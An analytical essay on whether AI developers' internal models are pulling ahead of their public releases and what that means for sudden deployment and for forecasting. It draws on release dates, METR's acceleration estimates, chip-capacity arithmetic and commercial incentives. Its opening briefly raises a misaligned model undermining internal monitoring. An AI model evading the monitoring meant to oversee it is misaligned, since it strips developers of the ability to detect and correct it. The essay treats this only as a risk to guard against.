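Safeguards for public release and for internal use overlap, but neither fully covers the other. A public filter has to withstand huge numbers of anonymous people trying to get around it, without blocking too many honest requests. A company knows who its internal users are, so it can record everything they do and tolerate far more false alarms. But a misaligned model with access to the monitoring system might be harder to guard against than any customer. A company could therefore have good reason to trust a model in public release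 but not in internal use, or the reverse.

A rule that made research depend on public release would also give companies a strong reason to rush their filters. Regulators could reduce that pressure by accepting a release to vetted outsiders, as in Project Glasswing, when a model was too easy to misuse. That would give up much of the public scrutiny Patel wants, but people outside the company could still learn what the model can do before the company uses it to build the next one.

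## What forecasts of sudden deployment get wrong

If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, whether by law or by choice, the public could one day get a great deal of AI progress in a single release. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Developers hold a lot of unreleased capability.
2. The reason for holding it back can disappear quickly.
3. The developer can then release it quickly and to very many people.

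If all three premises are true, people may face several steps of progress at once, with no time to adjust between them. Each premise has been true in at least one case, but the conclusion follows only if all three are true of the same capability at the same time, which is much rarer.

### How far ahead the internal models are

In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya argued that the gap between internal and public models could widen and that some important systems might never reach the public. They gave good reasons, but their only estimate of the gap was that models spend months in internal use.

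The dates of individual releases are firmer evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training, and o3 four months after announcing its results. Google took about four and a half months to start selling a successor to its olympiad model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. These delays start from different events and include time for testing, so they don't establish a trend, but they show no sign that the wait was getting longer.

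The length of a release delay doesn't show how much better the internal model is. The best measurements of that difference come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR scored released and unreleased models on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests.

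*If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) uses METR's chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model led by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the same chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about two months of progress.

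Few people would have been shocked if Anthropic had closed a gap of that size in one day, because a company that improves by 29 points a year and releases a new top model every three months already gains about 7 points with each release.

The gap was sometimes much larger than the average, particularly just after a new model reached the staff, and sometimes much smaller. dprkay found that two of the internal models led public models with the same date by less than 2 points, or about three weeks of progress. The scores also have wide margins of error and cover only one company. The chart stops in September, so it can't be used to check the more dramatic accounts from November.

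Those accounts are mostly testimony. The sources who told Mills that the internal models were far more powerful than the public ones gave no figures. The best support for their claim comes from mathematics. Anthropic's unreleased Claude produced the Riemann proof, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Anyone with the training can check a proof, so this is much better evidence than an anonymous opinion. But the proofs don't show how many months ahead the internal models are, and mathematics may be where their lead is largest.

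*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. He called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and said it had let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. His claim is about how much OpenAI's own work sped up, and he had a product to promote. If it's true, customers were already getting some of the benefit of the withheld model, because the products it helped to build came out sooner.

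Companies also give their models larger budgets for internal work than customers get. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a 36-hour research run at a laboratory, which used 31 million tokens, with the about 3 million that a subscriber could get from a $200 plan in the same time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the difference is closer to 10,000 times.

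Both figures could be right for different kinds of work. At the rate in Parekh's example, a subscriber would get about 7 million tokens in 88 hours. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 times as many in their 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and no release would give a subscriber that many. A customer can already buy the smaller research run for about $1,250 at list prices, but very few could pay for the larger one.

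### Faster research is different from a bigger stock

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of a report by METR. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that speedup by November below 4%.

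The speed of AI progress does not directly measure how much a company is holding back. A company could double its pace and release every model on the day it was ready, or work slowly and release nothing. The gap between a company's internal and released models depends on both how fast it progresses and how long it delays release. If progress doubles in speed and a company still takes three months to release a model, its internal model will be twice as far ahead of its released one in ability as before.

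Withholding models can also hide an acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one big step when Mythos arrived and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. That interpretation is hard to defend once internal models are included, and adding the latest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Forecasters who extrapolate from products on sale may therefore be relying on old data.

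Even so, outsiders had some warning. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, so forecasters who were astonished in November hadn't paid enough attention to public information.

METR's figure combines measurement and judgement. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers can examine the AECI scores themselves but have to trust METR about much of the rest.

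In informal reports, Anthropic's staff say internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how that could be consistent with AI progress only doubling in speed. Better models come from more training compute as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress through methods alone means finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to around ten, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. The calculation is rough, but a forecaster who took 12 as the speedup in overall progress would overestimate it by a factor of about six.

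There is also evidence that high benchmark scores overstate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) measures tasks by how long they take humans, and compares the length that benchmarks suggest models can handle with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

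Part of that difference may come from extrapolating the benchmark trend too far, since METR doesn't trust estimates above 16 hours. Real work is also messier than a test. Either way, a big jump in scores would probably feel smaller to users. By the time Fable 5 came out, people in the industry had told Techdirt that Mythos was "good and useful, but it's not magical."

### Which obstacles disappear quickly

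When cost is the obstacle, release tends to be gradual and fairly easy to foresee, because forecasters can track the price as it falls. Under the delay formula for heavy search, if costs fall tenfold a year, a buyer who will pay $500 for an answer gets it two years before one who will pay only $5.

When a shortage of chips delays a release, access expands in steps. Subscribers may wait months for a model and then all get it in the week that the company switches on a new data centre. Outsiders can often see the data centre being built, but they can't tell whether the company will use the new chips for customers or for its own research.

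When operational problems hold back a capability, developers usually release it in stages. Anthropic did this with its browser agent, which went from 1,000 testers to every paying customer in about four months. Each stage also gives outsiders notice of the wider release.

A rival's launch is the most likely cause of a truly sudden deployment, because it can quickly change a company's view of the risk of release, and nobody outside the rival knows the launch date in advance. Even so, Google took 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch to open Bard to the public, and it did so with a waiting list.

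The fastest wide release came after the US lifted its controls on Fable 5. Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day because it had released it before and already had the filters, prices and chips in place. The public had been using Fable 5 less than three weeks earlier, so the release gave them no new capability.

Companies also hold back different capabilities for different reasons, so no single event is likely to release them all. Cheaper chips wouldn't lead Meta to turn on face recognition, and a rival's smart glasses wouldn't give users a context window of 10 million tokens. Where a capability has two obstacles, such as high cost and missing filters, removing one may change nothing for months.

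A company can also deliberately release a large capability gain in stages. Delaney and Acharya suggested using the time before a public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers had it. Anthropic did roughly this with Project Glasswing a little over seven months later.

### How many people the chips could serve

Suppose every other obstacle disappears on the same day. The developer still has to run the model for everyone who wants it.

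As an invented example, take a developer with 100,000 chips to spare and a model that needs 16 chips for each running copy. That makes 6,250 copies. Suppose each copy writes 5,000 tokens a second, shared among all the people using it, and that demand averages half of capacity because traffic falls at night. If each user needs $d$ tokens a day, the number of daily users the developer can serve is

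$$\frac{6{,}250 \times 5{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \times 0.5}{d} = \frac{1.35 \times 10^{12}}{d},$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table shows how many people could use the model every day of the first month if no more chips arrived. The last two rows use the rates in Parekh's comparison.

| Kind of use | Tokens per user per day | Users served |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, with some reasoning | 10,000 | 135 million |
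| Regular coding help | 200,000 | 6.8 million |
| Agent, at the limit of a $200 plan | 2 million | 675,000 |
| Agent, as in the laboratory run | 20.7 million | 65,000 |

A sudden release could give a large part of the public access to a better chatbot within a month, but not to agents that work all day, which are more likely to change how companies operate.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A model that needed 64 chips per copy and ran at the same speed would serve a quarter as many people. A second delivery of 100,000 chips halfway through the month would double the numbers from then on, and the developer could also take chips away from older models. Anthropic did this in July to make room for Fable 5, cutting ordinary usage limits by a third. But giving every chat user in the table an agent like the laboratory's would take about 2,000 times the capacity, which would require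 years of building or a very large fall in the computing needed per token.

### Will the gap widen?

Patel thinks the leading companies will increasingly keep their best models to themselves. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that research doesn't need. The company has to build filters and user interfaces, arrange secure access through its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and publicity, and train the model for jobs such as designing slides. All of this slows work on the next model.

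Patel also expects the gains from selling to matter less. A company that believes it is close to superintelligence might make much more in the long run by getting there first than by selling its current models for a few more months. Companies might also fear a backlash from the public or the government if each new release put another group of people out of work, and they could avoid some of it by continuing their research in private.

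The policy writer Dean Ball sees strong commercial pressure to release models quickly and widely. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says companies earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up some of that time. He adds that companies are building enormous data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, which would make no sense if they could serve only a hundred or so approved customers.

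Ball was writing in June 2026 about the government's restrictions on models that Anthropic wanted to sell, but the argument applies equally to a delay that the company chooses. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $200 million a week, after running costs, for the 15 weeks before rivals match it, for a total of $3 billion. If the company waits five weeks and its rivals don't, the model earns $2 billion, which only covers the cost of training it.

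Whether a company should accept that loss depends on how much it values the research. If it values being first to superintelligence at $1 trillion, and skipping the release work for a week would raise its chance of being first by a tenth of a percentage point, that week is worth $1 billion, five times the lost sales. If it values being first at $100 billion, the week is worth only half the lost sales, and it would release the model. Nobody knows the right numbers, so two sensible executives could make opposite choices about the same model.

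Patel's company also needs someone to pay for its computing while it sells less. Investors might do so if they shared its confidence, but they would have to stay confident through repeated expensive training runs. It's easier to sell a weaker model and keep the best one for research. This would satisfy Ball's companies too, because a product only has to be better than what rivals are selling, and if every leading company holds back its best model, none loses many customers by doing so.

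If companies were all holding back their best models, a single release could end the arrangement in a day, because the others would have to respond or lose business. Anthropic faced this kind of pressure in July, when competition from GPT-5.6 Sol pushed it to include Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions. This is the strongest version of the sudden-deployment argument, because the stock of withheld capabilities could also be large.

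Up to the autumn of 2026, Ball's account fits the evidence better. Anthropic released a public model of the Mythos class nine weeks after saying it couldn't safely release the first one, and its internal models had only a small lead on average. Since then, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, and some of the people who spoke to Mills would like the best models to stay internal permanently. Their reason is danger rather than the incentives Patel describes, but it would also widen the gap.

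If Anthropic released nothing for six months and its research continued at 29 points a year, a 5-point gap between its best internal and public models would grow to nearly 20 points. Releasing the best internal model would then give the public about eight months of progress at once.

### Demonstrated, used internally or on sale

Many forecasters predict when AI will "achieve" something without saying who has to be able to use it. That was a small problem when companies released models soon after finishing them. When companies wait several months, the same forecast can be right or wrong depending on how someone reads "achieve."

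The question "Will Anthropic achieve a model more capable than its Opus line by 31 March 2026?" could mean at least three things, and the relevant date for Claude Mythos differs for each.

| Rewritten question | First true | 31 March | 31 May | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has Anthropic published test results for such a model? | 7 April | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do Anthropic's staff use such a model? | 24 February | Yes | Yes | Yes |
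| Can any member of the public buy access to such a model? | 9 June | No | No | No |

The last answer in the table is correct because the government's order allowed only a group of approved organisations to use the model on 30 June. The answer would have been yes if the question had been whether Anthropic had *ever* sold such a model to the public.

The correct answer to the question about staff was yes on 31 March, but Anthropic didn't publish the date until a week later. The leak in March had shown only that the company was testing a new model, so a judge who settled the question on 31 March would have had to guess. People who write questions about internal use should therefore allow time for evidence to come out and state how the question will be settled if none does.

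Forecasts about abilities need even more care than forecasts about models. If the question had been about an AI that can break into a company's network, Fable 5's release might not have counted because of its filters.

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is internal to AI companies. Lifland and colleagues define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. The forecast could come true without customers getting anything new that year, and a reader who took it as a prediction about products would then wrongly conclude that it had failed.

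Even a precise definition doesn't always settle whether a forecast came true. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report a few days later and concluded that the company had already passed it. The outcome of a forecast about this threshold would have depended on whether Anthropic or an outsider judged it.

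The simplest improvement is to ask separately whether a company will use a capability internally and whether it will sell it by the same deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a company will be using some capability internally by the end of 2027, and a 35% chance that it will be selling it by then. Since a company that sells a capability can also use it, the forecaster is giving a 25% chance that the company will end the year using the capability but not selling it.
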